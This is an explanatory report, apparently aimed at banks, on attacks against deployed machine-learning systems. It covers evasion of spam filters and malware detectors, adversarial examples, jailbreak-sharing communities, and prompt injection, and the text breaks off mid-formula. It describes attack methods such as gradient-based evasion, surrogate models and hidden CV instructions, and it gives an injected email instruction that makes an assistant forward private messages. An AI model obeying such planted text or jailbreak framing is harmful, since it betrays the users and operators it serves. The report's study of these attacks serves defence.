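# Automated and adversarial attacks on deployed machine learning systems: how they have developed and what they mean for banks

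## What counts as an attack on a deployed model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a fraud detector, for example, a developer gathers past payments, labels each one honest or fraudulent, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Once the owner starts using the model on new, unlabelled payments, it is a deployed model, meaning a trained model in service whose inputs come partly from people its operator does not control.

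Attackers can exploit those inputs. A spam filter has to process whatever strangers send, and an identity check has to process whatever an applicant holds up to the camera. The operator can guard the servers and keep the parameters secret, but cannot refuse the public's inputs without shutting down the service.

Training gives a model statistical regularities that hold well for inputs like the training examples but can fail badly on an input that an attacker has built to break them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) contrast machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use. Developers mostly adopt a defence because it appears to work, and a new attack may defeat it.

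Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, have a further weakness because they receive their operator's instructions and the material they are supposed to work on as a single run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command on the site's database.

### The families of attack

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. It came out in March 2025 and is still the latest final edition. A draft successor, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), appeared on 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, and it has a new index for them. An agent here is a language model that acts through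 tools, for example by reading mail or making payments. The definitions below come from the 2025 edition.

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a deployed model misjudges it, without changing the model. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Wild Patterns*, a keynote lecture by Biggio (2025), describes the attack as an optimisation problem. Suppose a detector computes a score $g(x)$ for each input $x$ and flags the input as malicious when the score is above zero. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes $g(x+\delta)$ as low as possible while keeping the size of $\delta$ under some limit $\varepsilon$. The limit represents what the change has to preserve. For example, a doctored photograph should still look like the same photograph to a person, and disguised malware still has to run. Many adversarial examples differ too little from the original for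 anyone to notice, but the definition does not require this, and some real ones are crude.

Most attacks on language models consist of text. A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get around restrictions on the model's output, typically by getting it to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, the model receives untrusted text alongside instructions from someone with more authority, usually the company that built the application, and treats the untrusted text as instructions too. In direct prompt injection, the user supplies that text. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in material the model reads while doing a task, such as a web page or an email. Its author may never use the application, and the victim is often the user. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a model built into an email program, where an injected instruction could make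 the model forward private messages to the attacker.

A jailbreak is defined by its aim, which is to obtain forbidden output, and a prompt injection by its method, which is to supply text that passes for an instruction. People often use the terms interchangeably, but an attack can be one without being the other. A customer who persuades a shop's chatbot to ignore its operator's instructions and grant an unauthorised discount has injected a prompt without necessarily obtaining anything the model's developer forbids. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a model that has no operator's instructions to override has jailbroken it without injecting anything. The two overlap when, for example, a planted web page carries a jailbreak inside an indirect injection.

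The last two families of attack are data poisoning and model extraction. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the model's training examples. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model to work out its structure or parameters. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker cannot copy a model exactly but can sometimes build a different one that performs about as well on the same task. They add that extraction is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker who knows more about a model can attack it more effectively.

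The rest of this report covers evasion, jailbreaks and prompt injection, each of which makes a deployed model produce an output it should not. Extraction also targets deployed models, but it can happen even when all the model's answers are correct, so it matters here only as a way to prepare for other attacks.

Poisoning can also be an attack on a deployed model, because some operators keep training their models on the input they receive. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations, so users could poison it just by sending it messages. Microsoft took it down within a day, after users had taught it to post offensive messages. The term "poisoning" is also used for some attacks that don't affect training. Many applications let a language model look things up in a store of documents before it answers. An attacker who plants a document there is said to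 poison the store, although no training takes place and the model's parameters don't change. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as indirect prompt injection, which seems right.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Security specialists traditionally sort attacks by what they damage. An attack on integrity makes the system give wrong outputs that suit the attacker. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system, for instance by feeding a model inputs that take enormous computation to process. An attack on privacy extracts information that the owner meant to keep private. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where the attacker wants the system to do something its owner has tried to prevent. Jailbreaks are a form of misuse.

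Biggio distinguishes integrity attacks from availability attacks by whether they disrupt normal operation. An integrity attack causes errors without doing so. For example, a fraud detector that misses one thief's payments still handles everyone else's correctly, so the usual measures of its accuracy will hardly change.

An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box to black-box access. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and structure and, in the strictest version, its training data, while a black-box attacker sees only what the model returns. In the optimisation problem above, a white-box attacker can compute how each small change to $x$ would move $g(x)$ and choose the changes that reduce it fastest. A black-box attacker has to find useful changes by trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues regard white-box access as a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing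 a system against the worst possible adversary. They regard black-box access as the most practical assumption, since it requires only the interface that ordinary users have. Between these extremes, an attacker might know what kind of model a company uses but not its parameters, or might know which features of an application the model takes into account. Vassilev and colleagues single out finance, healthcare and cybersecurity as fields where it is important to consider attackers who know the features.

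An attacker's trials are queries, which are inputs sent to a model to see what it returns. A query is more useful to the attacker when the model returns more information. If the model returns a confidence score, the attacker can tell that a small change helped even when the verdict stayed the same. If it returns only the verdict, each query shows only which side of the decision boundary the input falls on, and the attacker has to search along that boundary. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques for black-box evasion of classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An operator may or may not notice that many. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of the field since 2002, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat the number of queries and the computing power available to the attacker as part of the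 description of any threat.

An attacker can also avoid most or all of the querying by practising on a surrogate, a model that the attacker can study freely in place of the real target. The attacker trains the surrogate to do a similar job (sometimes on the target's own answers to queries), works out an attack with full white-box access to it, and then tries that attack on the target. The surrogate need not be as good as the target. In one of Biggio's experiments on detectors of malicious PDF files, the target had learned from 500 files and the surrogate from 100. Vassilev and colleagues describe how a team of researchers trained its own imitation of Proofpoint's commercial email protection system and used what it learned to get past the real one. Secrecy about a model's internals therefore protects it less than one might expect, and how much less depends on how well attacks carry over from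 one model to another.

Attackers also differ in which inputs they control. A fraudster controls the details of his own application, and a chatbot user controls her own messages. An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection controls only a document that the model will read at some point, not the model or the conversation. Vassilev and colleagues call this resource control, and more people have it when an agent reads more material.

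### Attacks on models and attacks with AI

News reports about "AI attacks" often describe criminals using AI to break into ordinary software or deceive people, rather than attacks on AI models. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, collects examples in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign against devices with weak passwords and no second login step, reportedly with credentials stolen in earlier incidents. AI made the campaign bigger, but the target was a password check, which has no learned patterns to exploit.

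Whether something counts as an attack on a deployed model depends on the target, whatever tool the attacker uses. A man who wears a wig to fool a face-matching system has attacked a model without using any AI. Someone who copies a model's parameters from an unprotected server has committed an ordinary intrusion, even though they stole a model, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such cases to older cybersecurity taxonomies. An attacker can also use one model to search for weaknesses in another.

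Another of GAO's examples is a borderline case. In June 2026 investigators found that someone had built a laboratory in which AI agents tested malicious code against different security products, to refine ways of escaping detection. Some security products recognise malware by fixed signatures, while others, such as Cylance's, use a trained model. Researchers have found an evasion attack against Cylance's model. If the agents were testing code against a product of that kind, they were searching for evasion attacks. Testing code against fixed signatures is a faster version of what malware authors have done for decades.

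### Hard cases

Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation, the class that includes evasion, as "a deliberate interference" with a system that forces it to perform poorly against its intended objectives and produce what the adversary wants. The interference need not be hostile, so red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's consent or for research, also counts. Most cases are clear under this definition, but a few are debatable.

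A borrower can raise a credit score without lying. Paying off a loan rightly raises it, because the score estimates the chance of repayment and a person with less debt is, other things being equal, more likely to repay. But the score may also rise if the borrower moves a balance from one card to another shortly before applying, even though the total debt and the chance of repayment stay the same. This closely resembles an adversarial example, because the input has changed but what it describes has not. On the most natural reading, it still isn't "interference", and so isn't an attack, because every figure is true and the lender asked for those figures. It is a close case, though, and a lender whose scores change much with such moves has reason to worry, because a dishonest applicant can make them too.

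A thief with a batch of stolen card numbers tries small purchases to see which are declined. Each attempt resembles a query to a model, since the thief sends an input and watches what comes back, but the thief is learning about the cards. The bank correctly declines a cancelled card, for example, because it is cancelled. Testing becomes an attack on a model when the thief takes a card known to work and varies the purchases to find out what the bank's fraud detector lets through. This is a black-box search in which the only feedback is whether each purchase is approved or declined. The two activities may look much alike to the bank for some time.

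Forged faces are the only case here that Vassilev and colleagues classify themselves, and they count them as evasion. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check by people trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. These people wore masks, used deepfakes, or presented pictures and videos of other people. The count includes only attempts the company noticed, so it is little guide to how many others succeeded. Wearing a rubber mask counts as an attack, even though it could be called ordinary impersonation and involves none of the subtle alterations that made adversarial examples famous. The definition depends on the model's output, and a face-matching model that accepts the wrong person has failed in the way the impostor wanted. If a deepfake instead convinces a clerk on a video call,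 no model has been attacked, though the fraud may be identical.

A web page can also mislead an agent by accident. Suppose an agent visits a page only to check the opening hours, finds old instructions telling readers to cancel their booking and make a new one, and follows them. Nobody intended this, so it is not an attack. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that arise without an adversary, and Tekeste and colleagues separate malicious inputs from natural errors and shifts in the data. Still, the agent failed for the same reason that indirect prompt injection is possible, because it mistook text it was reading for an instruction it had been given. If the page's author had written the same words for agents to find, they would have been an attack, and the agent's operator might be unable to tell the difference from the logs.

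## Evading classifiers, from spam filters to image recognition

Research on evading classifiers began with spam filters around 2004, about ten years before altered photographs made the subject famous. Spammers had been trying to evade the filters even earlier. Tekeste and colleagues complain that several recent surveys still date the whole field from 2014.

### Adding innocent words

The most popular statistical spam filters of the early 2000s used a method called naive Bayes. Training consists of counting how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Each word then gets a weight,

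$$\log \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{legitimate})},$$

which is positive if the word is commoner in spam and negative if it is commoner in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence, regardless of the words around it.

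Suppose the threshold is 4 and a message contains two suspicious words, with weights of 3 and 2. The total is 5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds three innocent words with weights of −0.5 each, the total falls to 3.5 and the message gets through. The recipient sees the same advertisement with three extra words at the end.

Spammers have difficulty knowing which words will make a message look legitimate. Paul Graham, whose essays had helped to popularise these filters, reported in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that spammers were already padding their messages with random dictionary words or passages from books, and that neither trick worked very well. A word picked at random is about as likely to occur in spam as in legitimate mail. Graham thought the most useful words were the names of a recipient's friends and the jargon of the recipient's job. These differ from person to person,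 and he saw no way for spammers to find them.

John Graham-Cumming tested this on POPFile, a free filter he had written, and presented the results at a conference at MIT in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes the experiment. He first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the modified messages got through. He then included a remote image in each message, which the recipient's mail program fetched when it displayed the message, so the sender knew that it had arrived. Graham-Cumming used these results to train a second filter, which Atwood's *POPFile vs. POPFile* calls an "evil" POPFile. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past the first filter.

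Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical. It took 10,000 messages to beat one person's filter, and it fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images. Microsoft's Outlook Express soon stopped loading them by default for unknown senders. But Wittel and Wu pointed out in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) that the effort might be worthwhile against a large group of people sharing one filter. A spammer could also learn something about a recipient's vocabulary without any feedback. In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list post of February 2004, Graham-Cumming described looking at uncommon words found online around his own email address. About 40% of them were "pure ham" (ham is legitimate mail). This worked less well than the feedback attack but was much easier.

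Wittel and Wu tried an even simpler approach, adding words that are common in English generally. They made 1,000 versions of one spam message, each with 100 added words. SpamBayes, a free filter, classified 943 of them as legitimate when the added words came from a list of common words, and none when they came from a dictionary. Another filter, CRM114, caught every version. The test used only one spam message and two filters, and critics objected that the messages had very little header information, which most real filters use heavily.

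### A game between spammer and filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was the first formal treatment of the problem, modelling it as a game between a classifier and an adversary. In the simplest version, each word the spammer adds lowers their utility by 1, and getting a message through raises it by 20. The spammer adds up to 20 words, starting with those the filter treats as the strongest signs of legitimate mail. If 20 words would not be enough, the spammer sends the message unaltered.

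A filter's designer can also work out this plan and modify the filter to account for it. For each message that looks legitimate, the modified filter identifies the spam messages that the spammer would have changed into it, and includes their probability when calculating how likely the message is to be spam. On a collection containing 481 spam messages, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 before tampering and all 481 afterwards. The modified filter missed 93 of the tampered messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

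That recovery depends on the spammer doing what the designer expects. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew the original filter's weights exactly and did not know that the filter had changed. When they let the two sides keep taking turns, the filter's performance never settled but swung back and forth between two levels. Words that spammers used heavily in one round counted as evidence of spam in the next, so the spammers dropped them, and the words then stopped counting as evidence of spam.

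Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), they measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker, using 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. Both compare a sum of weights with a threshold, but maximum entropy training sets the weights specifically to separate spam from legitimate mail. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the average number of test messages in brackets.

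| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best word list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Feedback, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Feedback, search for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The attacker without feedback chose words that were common in public sources of ordinary English, such as news articles, but rare in public collections of spam. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them.

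The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, missing 31% fewer spam messages at the same rate of false alarms, so a company choosing on accuracy alone would have picked it. But it was also much easier to evade once the attacker had feedback, because it gave some innocent words very large negative weights.

Whether 60,000 test messages is too many depends on what the attacker gains. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, while 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

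Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective remedy. The best word lists got more than 99% of the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter, and retraining on examples of the attack restored the filter's performance almost completely. However, they tested the retrained filter only against word lists that the attacker had compiled before the retraining. They wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

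### Evasion as optimisation

The filters above are linear classifiers, which score a message by a weighted sum of its inputs, so the best words to add are the same for every message. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one change depends on the rest of the input, and some researchers thought this would protect it. Biggio quotes a 2013 study in which Šrndić and Laskov attacked detectors for malicious PDF files. The attack succeeded half the time against a linear detector but on only 0.025% of files against a nonlinear one, and they concluded that the nonlinearity must be responsible.

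Biggio, Corona and colleagues showed in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013) that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too. They treated evasion as the optimisation problem described earlier and solved it by gradient descent. The gradient measures how much a small change in each input would raise or lower the score. The attacker makes a small change in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. This works for any classifier whose score varies smoothly with its inputs. The attacker aims for the lowest score, rather than one just below zero, because a slight adjustment of the threshold would catch a file that had only just crossed it.

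The PDF detectors counted keywords that describe a file's structure. Biggio and colleagues allowed attackers only to add keywords, because adding them is easy and removing them can corrupt the file. With the detectors set to give false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files, 5 to 10 additions were nearly always enough to evade the linear detector. A nonlinear detector of the kind that Šrndić and Laskov had tested was somewhat harder to evade, but more additions defeated it too. The survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this work as the first to show that attackers can evade nonlinear malware detectors.

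Neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple units, at first seemed much more robust than the other detectors because the attack's search method was weak. Far from the decision boundary, the network's score hardly changes, so the gradient is close to zero and the search stops almost immediately. Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate files, and the attack then succeeded much more often. Researchers have since overestimated the robustness of many proposed defences by testing them with weak attacks.

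### Adversarial examples

The best-known work on evasion came from researchers who were not studying security. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what image-recognition networks learn. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a particular wrong label. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. One of the networks was AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012. An average distortion of about 0.65% of the range of pixel values made it label a random selection of pictures as ostriches.

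Random changes are much less effective. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes less than a tenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The adversarial examples also tended to work on networks other than the one they were made for, even when those networks had been trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that random sampling would rarely find.

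*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation, which applies even to a weighted sum. For example, a linear classifier might have 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1. An attacker changes every input by 0.01, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones. Each change moves the score by 0.01 in the same direction, so together they move it by 10. If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.3.

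In general, let $n$ be the number of inputs, $m$ the average size of their weights and $\varepsilon$ the amount by which the attacker changes each input. The score then moves by

$$\varepsilon m n.$$

The score is a sum over the inputs, so the effect of changing each input by a fixed small amount grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and even a small photograph has thousands. An image attacker can therefore shift the sum with many tiny changes, much as a spammer does with a few large ones.

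Goodfellow and colleagues argued that although neural networks are not linear, developers build them mostly from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. If so, an attack that treats a network as linear should work. They computed the gradient of the error once for each image, then moved every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increased the error. A network that read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Each pixel changed by a quarter of the range from black to white, which was easy to see, but people could still read the digits.

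They also found that the network stayed wrong over a wide range as they moved further in the same direction. This is hard to reconcile with small pockets and suggests that the direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) supports this view. It describes single, barely visible patterns that, when added to natural images, cause a network to misclassify most of them.

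If near-linearity is the problem, less linear models should do better. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a type of network that responds strongly only to inputs close to a learned centre. It still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Such networks do not generalise well, however, and attempts to train deeper ones that resisted attack produced networks that performed poorly even on their training images.

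### Rival explanations

The linear argument shows how tiny changes can add up, but not why a network gives weight to patterns that people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that it does so because those patterns help it classify images correctly. They call the patterns non-robust features because a small change to the image can reverse them, even though they are highly predictive in ordinary data.

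In the most striking experiment, researchers altered images so that an existing network put each one in a different class, then labelled each image with that class. An altered picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. A new network trained only on these images could still classify ordinary ones, so the invisible changes must have contained real information about what cats look like, at least in that collection of photographs. On this view the network has made no error in learning, because it was trained to be accurate and learned to use everything that helped.

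Others have questioned how alien these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) provides some support for this. The perturbations from any one network look like noise, but averaging those from several networks for the same image can reveal a recognisable shape. In one case, the shape was a frog. A network had identified the original picture as a tree frog with 87.5% confidence, and after the researchers subtracted the frog shape, it chose "African chameleon" with 81.0%.

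Researchers also disagree about whether non-robust features are really useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial examples don't rely on such features. These examples seem to exploit ordinary bugs, specific to one set of weights.

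The explanations are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest, and each probably accounts for some adversarial examples. The proportions matter in practice because the causes differ in how easily they can be fixed. A developer might remove one model's blind spots by training it differently. But if the cause is a predictive pattern in the data, other models trained on the same data are likely to learn it too, and a model that ignores it may lose accuracy.

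### Two commercial products in 2019

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes two cases from 2019 in which researchers evaded commercial security products. In one, the security firm Skylight Cyber announced in July that it had found a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector. The same modification got most of the malicious programs the researchers tried past the detector, and the programs still worked. Cylance changed its product within days.

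The other case is the attack on Proofpoint's email filter mentioned earlier, which the US National Vulnerability Database lists as CVE-2019-20634. The researchers could imitate the model because Proofpoint's product put its scores in the headers of the emails it processed. Both cases were research exercises, so they show that the products were vulnerable, but not that criminals exploited the weaknesses.

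Both attacks resemble the spam research more than the work on ostrich images. A malicious program has to run and a fraudulent email has to persuade its reader, but neither has to look unchanged, so the researchers did not need to keep their alterations imperceptible. Proofpoint's scores also gave an attacker feedback, as Graham-Cumming's remote images did, but in much finer detail.

### What carried over

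Attackers of language models borrowed much from this work, including gradient search. Biggio cites a 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues, which used gradients to choose text that made chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse. Attackers also still benefit from feedback and from practising on a surrogate model.

The limit on the size of the change did not carry over as well to language models. In image research, a single number specifies how far the attacker may alter a picture, and success means a wrong label. A jailbreak can be any length and need not resemble an innocent request, and someone has to judge whether the answer it obtained was harmful. Biggio describes the image work as "toy problems" with a clear mathematical formulation. He considers attacks on language models more realistic, but says the security of these models is ill-defined, and so harder to evaluate, because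 alignment has no clear definition.

Image classifiers are still vulnerable. In October 2025 Biggio summed up the field as "still small progress after 20+ years". Training on adversarial examples has helped since early work by Goodfellow and colleagues, who used it to cut their network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they measured this against their own single-step attack, and the network was still highly confident in the mistakes it made.

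Biggio attributes the slow progress partly to the difficulty of measuring it. In simple cases, researchers can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given limit. In other cases, they run attacks and count how many fail, but an attack may fail because it is weak, as happened with the neural networks in 2013. Some widely used software libraries contained faulty versions of standard attacks.

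He is more hopeful about systems that have few inputs and face constrained attackers. In one of his examples, robust training raised a web firewall's robustness to adversarially modified SQL injection attacks from 40% to more than 90%. This roughly fits the linear argument. With fewer inputs, there are fewer small changes to add up, and a malicious database command must still work once disguised.

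## Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A classifier can fail only by giving an input the wrong label. A language model produces text that may itself be useful to an attacker, so the attacker often wants the model to work well. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime needs a correct answer. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) distinguishes adversarial examples, which cause errors, from jailbreaks, which bring out capabilities that the model has but its developer does not want used.

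Attackers computed thousands of small pixel changes to fool image models, but they can attack a chatbot by typing a paragraph, reading the reply and trying again in other words. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) point out in *Not what you've signed up for* that prompt injection takes less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model.

### Why refusal training leaves gaps

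In pretraining, a chatbot's developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, often by having people rate its answers. The refusal training makes some answers less likely, but the model can still produce them.

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is that models are trained to continue text plausibly, to do what the user asks and to refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can word a harmful request so that refusing it would conflict with the other two. In a control experiment that reversed the instructions creating this conflict, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers to the requests in the test set.

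The other reason is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. A model may be able to answer a request written in an unusual form even though none of its refusal examples resembled it. Classifiers also do badly on inputs unlike their training data, but here the model still processes the input well, and only its refusal training fails to generalize.

Wei and colleagues built attacks on these two ideas and tested them on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, then among the best models available. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red teaming and 317 others that both models refused when asked plainly. The attacks worked on all 32 and on more than 96% of the requests overall. An attack counted as successful if the answer was on topic, even if it was inaccurate, so these figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how useful their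 answers would have been to a criminal.

Both models are long out of date, but Wei and colleagues expected larger models to have the same competing aims, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards. Larger models might even be more vulnerable to unusual inputs, since they can process more of them, unless developers extended refusal training to match. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports some support for this second explanation, from tests that combined attack techniques that a model could resist individually. Developers have since improved their training, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that attacks were succeeding less often, though still about half the time when the attacker had ten tries.

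Developers also have trouble deciding what a model should refuse. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off all access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic understood the reason to be what it called a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" of Fable 5 (a universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests to the same model). The programmer Simon Willison collected accounts of the events, including one from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had seen the government's report. According to Moussouris, the model refused to review insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix the same code, and the testers then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes. She thought the model was working as intended, because people who defend software need this help. Refusal training can't settle a case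 like this, because an attacker and a defender may send the same request and want the same answer.

### Jailbreaks that people shared

Users began trading jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord and other sites over the following year, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared a jailbreak only once. The researchers concluded that most of the people sharing jailbreaks were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the busiest shared 36 over 250 days, moving quickly to new models.

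Most jailbreaks did not last long. Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 clusters with similar wording. More than 90% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts, and these small clusters lasted 42 days on average and involved two accounts. The 11 larger ones lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts. Perhaps people copied and varied the jailbreaks that worked, as Shen and colleagues suggest. Popularity is an imperfect guide to effectiveness, though, since commenters often argued about whether a prompt worked.

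New jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites about 23 days later. From September 2023, these websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks in the collection. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts, to avoid detection, and one cluster took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

Shen and colleagues tested five jailbreak prompts from each large cluster on 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade. GPT-3.5 answered 69% of the time on average, and 99.8% of the time with the best prompt. But it also answered 41% of the time with no jailbreak. The forbidden topics included legal advice and political lobbying, which the model often helped with anyway, so the 69% average overstates the jailbreaks' effect. OpenAI's November 2023 update cut the success rate below 10% for 71% of the prompts. The most effective ones still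 worked 48% of the time, and light rewording raised this to 86%.

Jailbreak detectors go out of date, as spam filters did. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and ordinary requests from 2023. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The decline was slow, but the people who wrote these jailbreaks were not trying to evade this detector.

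Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, dispute the idea of an arms race. They compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary chat in a collection of 2.2 million conversations, using measures such as vocabulary and predictability, and found negligible differences on nearly all of them. Users' attempts stayed about as complex over time, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. However, they counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if an automatic scorer rated the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if it rated the model's replies as toxic too. This method would classify a polite request that obtained dangerous instructions as ordinary chat, and an exchange of rude jokes as a successful jailbreak. The result is therefore probably better evidence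 about offensive language than about jailbreaks. It also covers only what people wrote, although programs now write jailbreaks too.

Reddit's r/ChatGPTJailbreak grew from 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it to more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site. Members were already moving to Discord, where outsiders find them harder to follow.

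### Instructions and data in one stream

Willison (2022) named prompt injection in September 2022, after Riley Goodside had posted examples in which text that GPT-3 was supposed to translate made it do something else. The name, introduced in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, comes from SQL injection, a comparison that Vassilev and colleagues also make.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database command and the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text as a value to look up or store, even if it contains SQL commands.

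The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous if it leads people to expect a similar fix. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. This looks like SQL injection because data has acted as an instruction. But a database handles commands and values separately, and parameterised queries use that separation. A language model only predicts the next token in a sequence, so it has no separation between instructions and data for a programmer to use. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing privileges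 the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks that users of language models can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage.

Developers label the text they give a model. Special markers show which parts come from the operator, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and training teaches the model to give some sources more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels. They trained a simple classifier to predict a passage's label from a model's internal activity, using the same passages under every label so that the classifier could not rely on the wording. When they then labelled a whole conversation as the user's, the classifier still rated passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as 85% likely to be reasoning and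 only 2% likely to be the user's words. The model was apparently identifying the source of the text by its style.

Attackers can make planted text more effective by imitating the style of a trusted source. In one set of such attacks, Ye and colleagues reworded the text so that it made the same argument but no longer resembled the trusted source, and the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that the attacks depended on style. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where their classifier measured the least confusion about the source to 70% where it measured the most.

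Better training might reduce the confusion, but Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it can't guarantee to eliminate it. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the list for a given word is the same whether the operator or an attacker wrote it. Suppose someone has to guess from the model's internal numbers whether they came from trusted or untrusted text, and the two are equally common. The lowest possible error rate is

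$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

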